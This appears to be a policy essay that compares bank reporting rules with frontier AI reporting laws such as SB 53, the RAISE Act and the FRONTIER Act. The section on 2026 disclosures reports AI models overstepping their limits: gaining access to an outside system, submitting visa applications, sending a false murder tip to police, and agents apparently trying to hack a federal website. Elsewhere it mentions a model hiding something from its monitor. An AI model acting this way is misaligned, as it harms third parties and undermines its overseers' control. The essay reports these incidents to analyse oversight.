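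Fixed dollar thresholds become stricter over time because a bank that only keeps pace with the economy eventually crosses them. In 2019 the agencies said they intended to adjust the tailoring thresholds periodically, and *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) reminded them of this. In January 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, suggested tying the thresholds to nominal GDP, which includes growth and inflation. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculates that this would raise the $100 billion threshold to about $142 billion and the $700 billion threshold to about $993 billion. Five banks would leave Category III, and two others, Synchrony and Flagstar, would no longer count as large banks.

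The Fed has not yet made the change. Reuters reported in September that the Fed was considering thresholds of about $150 billion and $1 trillion, according to the Chinese newspaper 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026). On December 1, Bowman testified that the Fed was still developing a proposal, which would update its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports her saying that some of those thresholds had not changed in four decades. The Fed can't change all of the thresholds itself. Only Congress can change the requirement to stress-test banks in the $100 billion tier, for example, but the Fed added that tier's reporting and liquidity requirements and could relax them.

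Indexing a reporting threshold keeps it at the same level relative to the economy, but can't show whether the original level was right.

### Staying below a line

A threshold gives a firm just below it a reason to stop growing. Banks told Reuters that crossing $100 billion can cost tens of millions of dollars a year in compliance staff, stress testing and reporting systems. Suppose a bank with $99 billion in assets earns 1% a year on them, and crossing the line would cost it $40 million a year. Growing to $101 billion would bring in only $20 million more a year, and the bank would need to reach $103 billion to break even. It might therefore stay below the line or wait for a merger large enough to carry it well past.

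Lawyers and analysts quoted in the Reuters story expect higher thresholds to lead to mergers that banks have been putting off. The number of past deals is weak evidence that banks have avoided mergers because of the thresholds. Banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks or thrifts in ten years, but seven of those came in 2025, more than twice the average for the other nine years, even though the thresholds hadn't changed. Banks may have expected them to change, or thought the new administration would approve more deals. The lawyers and analysts also stand to gain from higher thresholds.

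A better test would check whether unusually many banks are just below a threshold such as $100 billion and unusually few just above it, as we should expect if avoidance is common. But there are so few banks near that size that even real clustering would be hard to distinguish from chance. Researchers can learn more from thresholds that divide the thousands of small banks, such as the one Rezende and Wu used to study examination schedules.

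### A 2006 exemption for small holding companies

Regulators often treat an exemption from reporting as a benefit to the firm. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2019) tested this assumption using a change the Fed made in March 2006. Until then, bank holding companies with at least $150 million in assets had to file the FR Y-9C, a detailed quarterly report on the whole group. The Fed raised the threshold to $500 million, so companies between the two amounts could file a much shorter report on the parent company alone.

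According to Bisetti's slides, the Fed's staff had relied on the lost filings for off-site monitoring and for choosing which companies to inspect. The banks inside these groups still filed Call Reports, but those don't cover the parent's other businesses.

The exempted companies saved the cost of the longer form, but their market value fell by 7% relative to the book value of their equity. For a company with $40 million in book equity and a market value of $60 million, a 7% loss is $4.2 million, far more than filing such a form costs.

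The Fed had probably been doing some of the shareholders' monitoring for free. When it checks a company's quarterly reports, managers find it harder to make the accounts look better than they are or to spend the company's money on themselves. After the change, the companies managed their reported earnings more and appeared to pay for more internal audits, according to the published version of *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*. The losses were also larger at companies with nonbank subsidiaries, as one would expect if the missing group accounts were the cause.

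The result comes only from companies with a share price, and most holding companies this small don't have one. The Fed also relaxed capital rules for the same companies in 2006, which might explain part of the fall. And a loss to shareholders is different from a loss to depositors or the insurance fund. Still, the study is good evidence that a report can be worth more to a firm's owners than it costs to prepare.

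### The lines in AI rules

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

US laws and bills use a compute threshold of 10²⁶, ten times as high, and add financial tests to decide which developers have heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act figures below come from the July summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

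| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties at that level |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer of a model above 10²⁵ operations | Risk assessment and a safety report to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a model above 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports |
| SB 53, large developer | Also more than $500 million in revenue the previous year | Published safety framework, internal-use summaries |
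| FRONTIER Act | Developer of a model above 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Framework, annual audit, registration, reports on internal risks |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization |

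The federal bill's $1 billion threshold includes affiliates and covers the previous 36 months, so it averages about $333 million a year. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

The bill joins its tests with "and", whereas the bank categories use "or". Suppose a developer called Cedar AI trains models above 10²⁶ operations and spends $4 billion over three years, but does not deploy the models and earns only $20 million. It fails the revenue test for a large developer, so it does not have to produce a safety framework, undergo an annual audit or report on the risks of internal use. It also does not have to issue a transparency report until it deploys a model. The government would hear from Cedar only if Cedar had a critical safety incident and reported it. A revenue test protects start-ups with little money, but it also exempts developers like Cedar that have billions to spend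 and little revenue.

### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of the compute used in the main training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

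Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The other two models below are invented.

| Model | N | D | Estimate | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (US)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse model | 50 billion in use, of 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

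The sparse model has as many parameters as the larger model but uses only a twentieth of them on each token, so training it takes a twentieth of the compute. Many recent models are sparse in this way.

An advantage of a compute threshold is that an official who knows a model's parameter count and number of training tokens can check the developer's compute figure in a minute. But this calculation covers only the main training run, and developers now do a growing share of training afterward.

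### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Lawmakers based thresholds on compute because they can't measure danger directly. A developer also knows roughly how much compute a run will need before it starts, so a rule can apply before anyone has tested the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that a rule triggered by dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. But they think compute is a poor substitute for measuring danger and is becoming a worse one.

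One reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the main run used about 99% of training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry observers who said that later stages used 10% to 20% of training compute by mid-2025.

The FRONTIER Act would count compute from both the original training run and later "substantial" modifications. It should therefore cover most models that cross the threshold only when fine-tuning is included, a case the 2024 Commerce proposal left unclear. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't help if reinforcement learning produces more ability per operation than the original run, because two models with the same total compute could then differ greatly in what they can do.

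It is also unclear whether the total should include the compute a model uses to write its practice answers or generate artificial training data, or the operations lost when a run crashes and engineers restart it from an earlier point. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't consider such questions unanswerable, but warn that states could answer them differently, so that the same model is covered in one state and exempt in another. A developer near the threshold would also have an incentive to choose the counting method that gives the lowest total. Relabeling some operations is much easier than shrinking a bank, so avoidance may be a bigger problem for compute thresholds than for asset thresholds.

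Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates a larger gap. A student model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a fifth of the EU threshold. Its teacher might have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶. The student can pick up many of the teacher's skills, especially in a narrow field, but a rule that counts only the student's own training would treat it as a minor model. A rule that covers the company could still reach the student if the same company built both models, but a different company that built the student might have no reporting duties.

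A training compute threshold does not count the computation a model uses when it runs. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, spent time reasoning before it answered, and did better on many tasks when it had more time. A company can also run hundreds of small models in parallel on one problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask why these models together should be less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. After filing a report, a developer can change how long a model reasons and how many models run in parallel without any new training.

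These problems mostly make a threshold miss dangerous models, but falling hardware costs can make it cover too many harmless ones. The July FRONTIER Act addresses only overcoverage, since it would let the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the compute threshold. Allowing only increases makes sense for bank asset thresholds because inflation pushes asset values up, but regulators need to be able to move compute thresholds in either direction, as the EU allows the Commission to do.

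### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the developer. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is illustrative, and they say a law could count only compute spending or combine financial and compute tests.

They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. A pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's failure to manage its risks can quickly make a safe product dangerous. They think an AI model is more like a bank's product, because its safety depends on monitoring, security and the other systems around it.

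Covering the company also brings in risks that don't belong to any one model, such as a developer failing to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies or quietly abolishing the committee that reviews dangerous experiments. Covering the company also avoids the question of when a changed model becomes a "new" one. Under this plan, a covered developer would report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities it had found in any model it was training, storing or deploying. Ashby AI, the invented company that used one model internally for a year, would have to keep reporting on that model even if it trained nothing else.

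The obvious way to evade a spending test is to divide the research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already deals with this, for example through the tests of common control in bank regulation, and that it would be easy to spot among the five to ten US firms at the frontier. They seem right about deliberate evasion. The FRONTIER Act's rule on affiliates serves the same purpose as those tests.

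Honest accounting could be a bigger problem. If a developer buys $3 billion of chips and spreads the cost over five years, it records $600 million a year, which is below the threshold. If the law counts the full purchase when the developer pays, the developer is far above it. The sample text doesn't settle which method applies, and coverage also depends on whether a project aims at broad, humanlike abilities, which a company could dispute. Still, accountants and auditors have far more experience with questions about spending than anyone has with counting training operations.

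A dollar threshold also goes out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need fewer changes than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. They may be right, but the Federal Reserve has left some of its dollar thresholds unchanged for forty years, and AI spending has been growing much faster than the economy.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take most seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion, such as a small firm that distills a leading model. They argue that the leading developers would still need special oversight, since new risks are likely to appear there first, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Lowering the spending threshold would bring in many harmless start-ups and still miss a group that works with a few million dollars and a downloaded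 model.

A law could instead cover any developer that crosses either a compute or a spending threshold, an option they mention but don't develop. Cedar AI would then have to file the same reports as its better-known rivals, and so would a company that spent billions on reinforcement learning while staying under 10²⁶ operations. The agency would receive some unnecessary reports from companies with large budgets and unremarkable models, but probably not many, because few companies spend $1 billion a year on AI research.

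## Reporting by calendar and reporting by event

A reporting law must specify which developers report and when. A bank files its Call Report after every quarter, even an uneventful one, while a developer in California reports a critical safety incident only if one occurs. California's SB 53 uses both methods. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists a quarterly filing on the risks of internal use alongside the incident reports.

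### The delay built into a calendar

Suppose a firm reports every T days, and each report is due L days after the period ends. An event that is equally likely to happen on any day will on average happen halfway through the period. It then waits T/2 days for the period to end and another L days for the report:

average wait = T/2 + L

longest wait = T + L

A quarter lasts about 91 days, and most banks have 30 days after it ends to file the Call Report. On average, an event is therefore reported about 76 days after it happens, and an event on the first day of the quarter is reported after about 121 days. Filing monthly with the same 30-day lag would cut the average only to about 45 days. These figures assume that the firm notices the event immediately and files on the last permitted day.

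A delay of 76 days matters more in AI than for most bank loans. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for the evaluation organization METR that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. They measure length by how long a skilled person would take, and count a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. At that rate, the length grows by about 60% (2^(76/110) − 1) during the average wait for a quarterly form, more than doubles during the longest wait, and grows by about 10% over 15 days.

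The doubling time seems reliable enough for this purpose. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Growth during the average wait would then be between 55% and 70%. The task lengths were much less certain. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out a bias from METR using more capable people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

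The trend also combines many developers' models, most of them tested on software tasks. One company's models improve in jumps, and a model that can work for longer isn't necessarily more dangerous. Even so, an official reading a quarterly form should expect some of it to describe a model the developer has already replaced.

### Event reports in finance

Financial regulators require event reports in addition to scheduled ones when they can't wait for the next form. A bank that suspects a customer of laundering money, for example, must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, a Treasury bureau that collects financial intelligence. The bank has 30 days from when it first detects the suspicious facts, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. If the matter is urgent, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

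Since 2022, banks have also had to tell their federal supervisor about serious computer-security incidents within 36 hours. An incident qualifies if it has materially disrupted the bank's operations or is reasonably likely to. A phone call or an email is enough, since the purpose is to warn the supervisor while the bank is still working out what happened.

Public companies have a similar arrangement with their investors. They have long filed a quarterly report, Form 10-Q, due 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends. A company that files at the 40-day deadline reports an event about 86 days after it happens, on average. Companies must report certain events sooner, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of the chief executive, by filing Form 8-K within four business days.

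Most of those events are easy to recognize, such as the departure of a chief executive. In December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added one that is harder to recognize, a material cybersecurity incident. For these incidents, the four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and the company must decide "without unreasonable delay".

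### Deadlines for AI incidents

Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* contrasts SB 53's 15-day deadline with the 72 hours in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. New York then chose 72 hours for its RAISE Act, and the federal FRONTIER Act would do the same.

| Rule | General deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | In force |
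| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | Bill |

SB 53 shortens the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The FRONTIER Act also has a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life. In January, Illinois's SB 315 will add a third state duty to report incidents.

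The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU code sets specific deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first report can be short and uncertain because the developer will have to correct it later.

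Deadlines of two days for a power grid failure and ten days for a death can be defended, because a failing grid can get worse by the hour and it may take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death. The American 24-hour deadlines depend on what harm could still happen, which seems a better guide to urgency than the type of harm already done.

### Where triggers fail

An event report arrives d + m + c days after the event, where d is the time the developer takes to discover the event, m is the time it takes to decide whether the event qualifies, and c is the legal deadline. If the deadline runs from discovery, the developer must decide within c, so m is zero. Legislators argue mostly about c. If a developer takes 80 days to discover an incident, cutting the deadline from 15 days to three reduces the total delay from 95 days to 83.

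SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, although a California State Assembly committee analysis describes the 15 days as running from the incident itself, which can be months earlier. A deadline that ran from the incident would give developers a strong reason to look for problems quickly, but it would also put them in breach whenever they found one more than 15 days old. Some might prefer not to search their old records.

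Deciding what qualifies can be just as difficult. Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer counts only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the committee analysis describes a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who finds that a model hid something from its monitor would have to judge whether this made such a disaster materially more likely, and two sensible engineers could easily disagree. Summaries of the law also differ. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes a loss of control that causes major property damage, while Goodwin's account refers to death or bodily injury.

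Bank regulators faced this problem when they wrote the 36-hour rule. Their 2020 proposal covered incidents that could cause harm, and banks objected that they would have to report countless minor events. The final rule covers only incidents that actually harm a computer system and have disrupted, or are likely to disrupt, the bank's business. The 36 hours begin when the bank "determines" that an incident qualifies, which gives the bank time to investigate but means a slow investigation can delay the notice.

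A loose definition of what must be reported, combined with heavy penalties for failing to report, produces too many reports. A bank that fails to report a money launderer may face a large fine, while an unnecessary suspicious activity report takes only some staff time, so banks file when in doubt. FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal 2023. The agencies behind the 36-hour rule expected about 150 notices a year. Officials can follow up 150 notices by phone, but they need software to sort through millions of reports, and investigators will never read most of them closely.

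Some public companies over-reported too, using the new 8-K item for cyberattacks they hadn't found to be material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to report such attacks under a different item so that investors could still recognize the material ones. AI regulators could copy this simple fix by setting up one channel for incidents that meet the legal definition and another for anything else a developer thinks officials should know.

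Underreporting is harder to detect than overreporting. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to failures in its controls against money laundering. The Justice Department found that the bank's automated system had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years, about $18.3 trillion in all. Counting the suspicious activity reports that TD did file would not have revealed this.

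Suppose a developer's models cause an average of four reportable incidents a quarter, independently of one another. If the developer detects 90% of them, it has only about a 3% chance of reporting none (e^−3.6). If it detects 5%, the chance is about 82% (e^−0.2). An official who knew the true rate would find a quarter with no reports very suspicious. But officials don't know the true rate, and if incidents are rare, a careful developer and a careless one will both usually report nothing.

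An AI law could require a quarterly notice that no incident had occurred, similar to the "no change" notices in the 2024 Commerce proposal. The notice would also include the number of sessions the developer had checked and the date of the oldest records it had not yet reviewed. It would arrive too late to help in an emergency, but it would help officials judge how far to treat a lack of incident reports as evidence that no incidents had occurred.

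### The disclosures of 2026

Several disclosures by Anthropic show how much of the delay can come before discovery.

| What the model did | When | Anthropic's discovery | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test | January | August | Public in September |
| Submitted 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | State Department on October 8 |
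| Sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website | July 18 | Apparently late September | Police on October 7 |

The visa applications went through the State Department's public online form, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. A State Department official told them that the department had processed none of the applications and that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic gave notice roughly one to two and a half weeks after it discovered the applications. By then, the May application had gone unreported for at least 130 days and the August ones for 38 to 68 days.

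In the Philadelphia case, the model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it from Anthropic 81 days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized the company for taking two months to tell them. If Anthropic found the tip in late September with the others, most of that time passed before the company knew about it. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the notice forward by about two weeks at most, while better monitoring could have brought it forward by more than two months.

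A quarterly form would have been a little slower still. Anthropic found these incidents near the end of the third quarter, so a form with a 30-day lag would have been due on October 30, about three weeks after the company told the agencies.

The January incident took the longest to surface. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in late July. SecurityWeek reports that this review missed a separate batch of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR's outside investigation. An honest report filed in July could therefore have been incomplete.

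Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers the police tip and other cases. The company judged these cases to have had minimal real-world impact and to be much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. It withheld the names of the organizations involved, partly at their request, and limited the details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The visa applications and the police tip probably fell outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt and the risk of catastrophe hardly changed. An official who was told only about incidents that met that definition might never have heard of them.

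OpenAI disclosed even milder behavior on September 25, when it announced that its agents had used two SEC websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents had accessed public information, and that OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials or changes to the agency's systems. The company discovered the activity during a continuing review of its agents' internet use in training and evaluation. It was notifying organizations that might have been affected, and stressed that a notice did not necessarily mean there had been a security incident.

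That policy is sensible for a company that isn't yet sure what its models did, but it would produce a lot of reports if every developer followed it. It also didn't catch everything. On the same day, the research lab Transluce announced that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Transluce also found activity aimed at other federal and state agencies, but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI. If outsiders can't tell whose agent visited a website, the affected agency may not know which company to question, and the responsible company may not know it has anything to report.

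### The White House's demand for reports

On October 4, President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and other officials. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that its first job was to write a report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's responsibilities. Five days later, after Anthropic's disclosure, the task force's leaders told companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the directive as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

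The legal basis is weak. The statement calls reporting "a critical national security obligation" and refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but it cites no statute. Trump has called his September accord with AI executives "morally binding", which suggests that it is not legally enforceable. Curi and colleagues note that the task force did not explain how it would enforce the demand or punish a company that did not report. A company might still comply to protect its government contracts and reputation, but that gives officials less certainty than a legal duty would.

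Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the basis for the 2024 Commerce proposal, may have given the government a stronger option. But a mandatory request under that law would have taken some preparation, while a one-page statement let officials act the day they heard from Anthropic.

The statement also doesn't define "incident" and gives no deadline beyond "immediately". Read literally, it might cover an agent that opened a public Census page in an unexpected way. Developers could report everything, as banks do with suspicious activity, or decide for themselves what to report.

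The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period ending on February 12, 2027. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, will build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). A White House account of the October 15 meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. The reporting system could still define what counts as an incident and when the time limit for reporting one begins, but without a law to enforce these definitions, a developer that disagreed with them could probably ignore them without being fined.

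## How firms influence the figures they report

A law can set who reports and when, but the firm still supplies the figures. A figure can mislead because the firm entered something false, deliberately or by mistake, because it was true only on the reporting date, or because the rules let the firm choose a flattering method. A firm can also move assets into an entity that the form doesn't cover. These problems need different checks. For example, a heavy fine may deter deliberate false reporting, but it won't help a clerk who has misread an instruction.

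### False entries

Edit checks do little to detect invented loans. In 1999, the First National Bank of Keystone, in West Virginia, reported about $1.1 billion in assets. That summer, examiners contacted the companies that collected payments on the bank's loans and learned that about $515 million of the loans did not belong to the bank. Keystone's outside auditor had approved its accounts a few months earlier.

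### Figures that are true for a few days

A repurchase agreement, or repo, is a short-term loan in which the borrower hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back. The securities normally stay on the borrower's balance sheet. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), the court-ordered investigation of Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, describes a variant called Repo 105. Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 in cash and, because of the extra collateral, recorded the deal as a sale. It used the cash to pay off other debts, so both its assets and its debts shrank. It usually took the securities back seven to ten days later, once the new quarter had begun.

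Lehman removed $38.6 billion this way at the end of its fourth quarter of 2007, $49.1 billion the next quarter and $50.38 billion the quarter after that. At the last of those dates, its reported net leverage (roughly, assets divided by equity) was 12.1, according to Valukas's figure quoted in Accounting Today. Without Repo 105 it would have been about 13.9.

These deals cost more than ordinary repos, but selling the real estate and loans that Lehman wanted to get rid of would have meant large losses. A former financial controller told Valukas that the deals had "no substance". Valukas did not decide whether the sale treatment met the accounting standard, but he found that Lehman's accounts misleadingly described all its repos as loans, so the case involved a false statement as well as well-timed deals. The Securities and Exchange Commission's monitors could ask Lehman for internal information,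 but discretionary access reveals little about a practice that nobody thinks to ask about, and the monitors knew nothing about the program.

A daily average makes this kind of timing much less useful. Suppose a bank has $28 billion in equity and holds $400 billion in assets for the first 84 days of a 91-day quarter, then moves $50 billion off its balance sheet for the last seven.

quarter-end assets = $350 billion, or 12.5 times equity

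daily average = (84 × 400 + 7 × 350) / 91 ≈ $396 billion, or 14.1 times equity

The true ratio for most of the quarter was 14.3. To bring the daily average down to $350 billion, the bank would have to keep the assets off its books all quarter, which is nearly the same as actually being smaller. An average of the three month-end figures is a weaker check, because the bank could move the assets off its books at each month-end and still report $350 billion. It would need 21 days of transactions instead of seven.

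Large banks seem to do something similar at year-end to look less important to the world financial system. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, gives each large bank a score based on 13 indicators (12 until 2021), such as its size and its dealings with other banks. A higher score can mean a higher capital requirement. Ten of the original 12 indicators, with nearly 87% of the weight, used year-end figures (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021, *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*).

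Based on estimated quarterly scores for 166 EU banks from 2014 to 2020, up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements in at least one year if they had not shrunk at year-end, including three that stayed off the list of systemically important banks. The capital saved came to more than €31 billion a year.

Taxes or customers' own year-end habits could explain some of this. To account for that, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, used data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022, which included years before the capital rule took effect. After the rule arrived, banks close to a scoring threshold, which had the most to gain from shrinking, began cutting their derivatives at year-end by more than other banks did. The study attributes some €30 trillion of the year-end fall in derivatives, or about half, to the rule. That figure is face value, and the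 money at risk is far smaller. The results for repos were weaker.

The IIF (2024), a trade group for banks, said there was only a remote chance of banks window dressing their scores, and it opposed daily or monthly averages. Its claim about window dressing is hard to reconcile with the study's results. In a later letter, ISDA, SIFMA and IIF made a better argument about derivatives. Banks periodically cancel contracts that offset each other, so a daily average would include contracts that build up between cancellations. The groups asked for monthly values instead, but banks can window dress at month-end as well as at year-end.

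Regulators have mostly favored averages over single-date figures. In 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed using averages for several indicators that banks now measure on one date a year, and EconoTimes reported on December 1 that the Fed was preparing to finalize the wider rule. The Bank for International Settlements' *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework* (2026) announced the committee's final amendments on October 16.

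### Favorable choices within the rules

A bank that trades securities reports its value-at-risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. It calculates the figure with its own model, and regulators set its capital requirement for trading at three to four times the result. The bank can therefore lower its capital requirement by choosing assumptions that make markets look calmer.

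Supervisors can check the forecast later by counting the days on which losses exceeded it. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, did this for 497 bank-quarters between 2002 and 2013 at large American, European and Canadian institutions. With 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate model should produce an average of 0.63 breaches. The banks averaged 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 during it, although the overall average of 0.54 was close to the expected number.

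When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them at once.

A weak bank's model might also simply have failed in the crisis. To test this, Begley and colleagues used a rule that brings extra scrutiny and usually a higher capital charge after a bank's fifth breach in a year. Banks that had just reached the fifth breach already faced much of the penalty for getting caught, and they had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Some of those banks may have had worse models to begin with, but a gap that large is hard to explain by poor modeling alone. A bank's total can be too low without any single assumption being false, which makes this kind of underreporting much harder to punish than Keystone's missing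 loans.

### Mistakes, and what examiners corrected

In April 2014, Bank of America announced that it had overstated its regulatory capital by about $4 billion. It had been accounting incorrectly for certain notes it took on when it bought Merrill Lynch in 2009. The bank found the error itself after years of filings and had to suspend a planned increase in payments to shareholders.

Outsiders often can't tell a mistake from a deliberate understatement. *Financial statements and reality*, a study of Call Report revisions, concluded that banks with new problems often significantly underreport them, "intentionally or not". But honest mistakes should fall in both directions, so researchers can check whether the errors lean one way.

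Gunther and Moore (2002), in *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams*, compared the original versions of 25,514 year-end bank Call Reports for 1996 to 1998 with the versions on record in May 2000. Among banks that had no examination in the year after the report, 2.1% had revised their capital upward and 2.8% downward. Among banks examined in the first quarter of that year, 2.3% had revised it upward and 6.3% downward. The revisions that examiners prompted therefore seem to have been mostly downward.

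The clearest results concern loan-loss provisions, which are amounts a bank deducts from its profits to cover loans it expects to go bad.

| First examination after the year-end report | Reports | Share with provisions later raised |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5,426 | 2.69% |
| Second quarter | 4,780 | 1.36% |
| Third quarter | 4,542 | 1.08% |
| Fourth quarter | 3,514 | 0.68% |
| None that year | 7,252 | 0.72% |

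The share was 13.46% where a first-quarter examination ended in a worse rating. Examiners visit weak banks more often, so Gunther and Moore also used the time left in each bank's examination cycle, which affects when examiners arrive but shouldn't otherwise affect revisions. The effect remained, and it appeared even at banks with good ratings, where supervisors rely most on the forms.

Few banks made these corrections, but the corrections were large. Banks that were examined in the first half of the year and raised their provisions did so by an average of more than 0.6% of assets, when a typical bank earned about 1.2%. The study probably understates what examiners achieved, because many banks would have recorded a newly found loss in their next report instead of amending the last one. The late 1990s were also a calm period, and Gunther and Moore expected more underreporting in a downturn,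 when examiners would be busiest with failing banks. *Supervising failing banks* likewise finds that stricter supervision during the 2008 crisis led banks to recognize more losses.

### Cheaper checks

Examining every figure would defeat the purpose of a form. Edit rules catch figures that contradict each other, and requiring averages over the reporting period limits how much firms can improve their figures by timing their activity around the reporting date. A signed attestation makes it harder for an executive to claim not to have known that a figure was wrong, but it doesn't prevent errors the executive is unaware of.

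Penalties can be larger for lies than for errors. Under federal law, a national bank faces a fine of up to $2,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, for a false report if it can prove that the error was inadvertent and that it had reasonable procedures to avoid such errors. The daily limit rises to $20,000 for most other false reports, and to the lesser of $1 million or 1% of the bank's assets for knowing or reckless ones. The lower limit for inadvertent errors gives banks a reason to check their own work. But Begley and colleagues point out that a bank short of capital may risk a later penalty in return for immediate relief.

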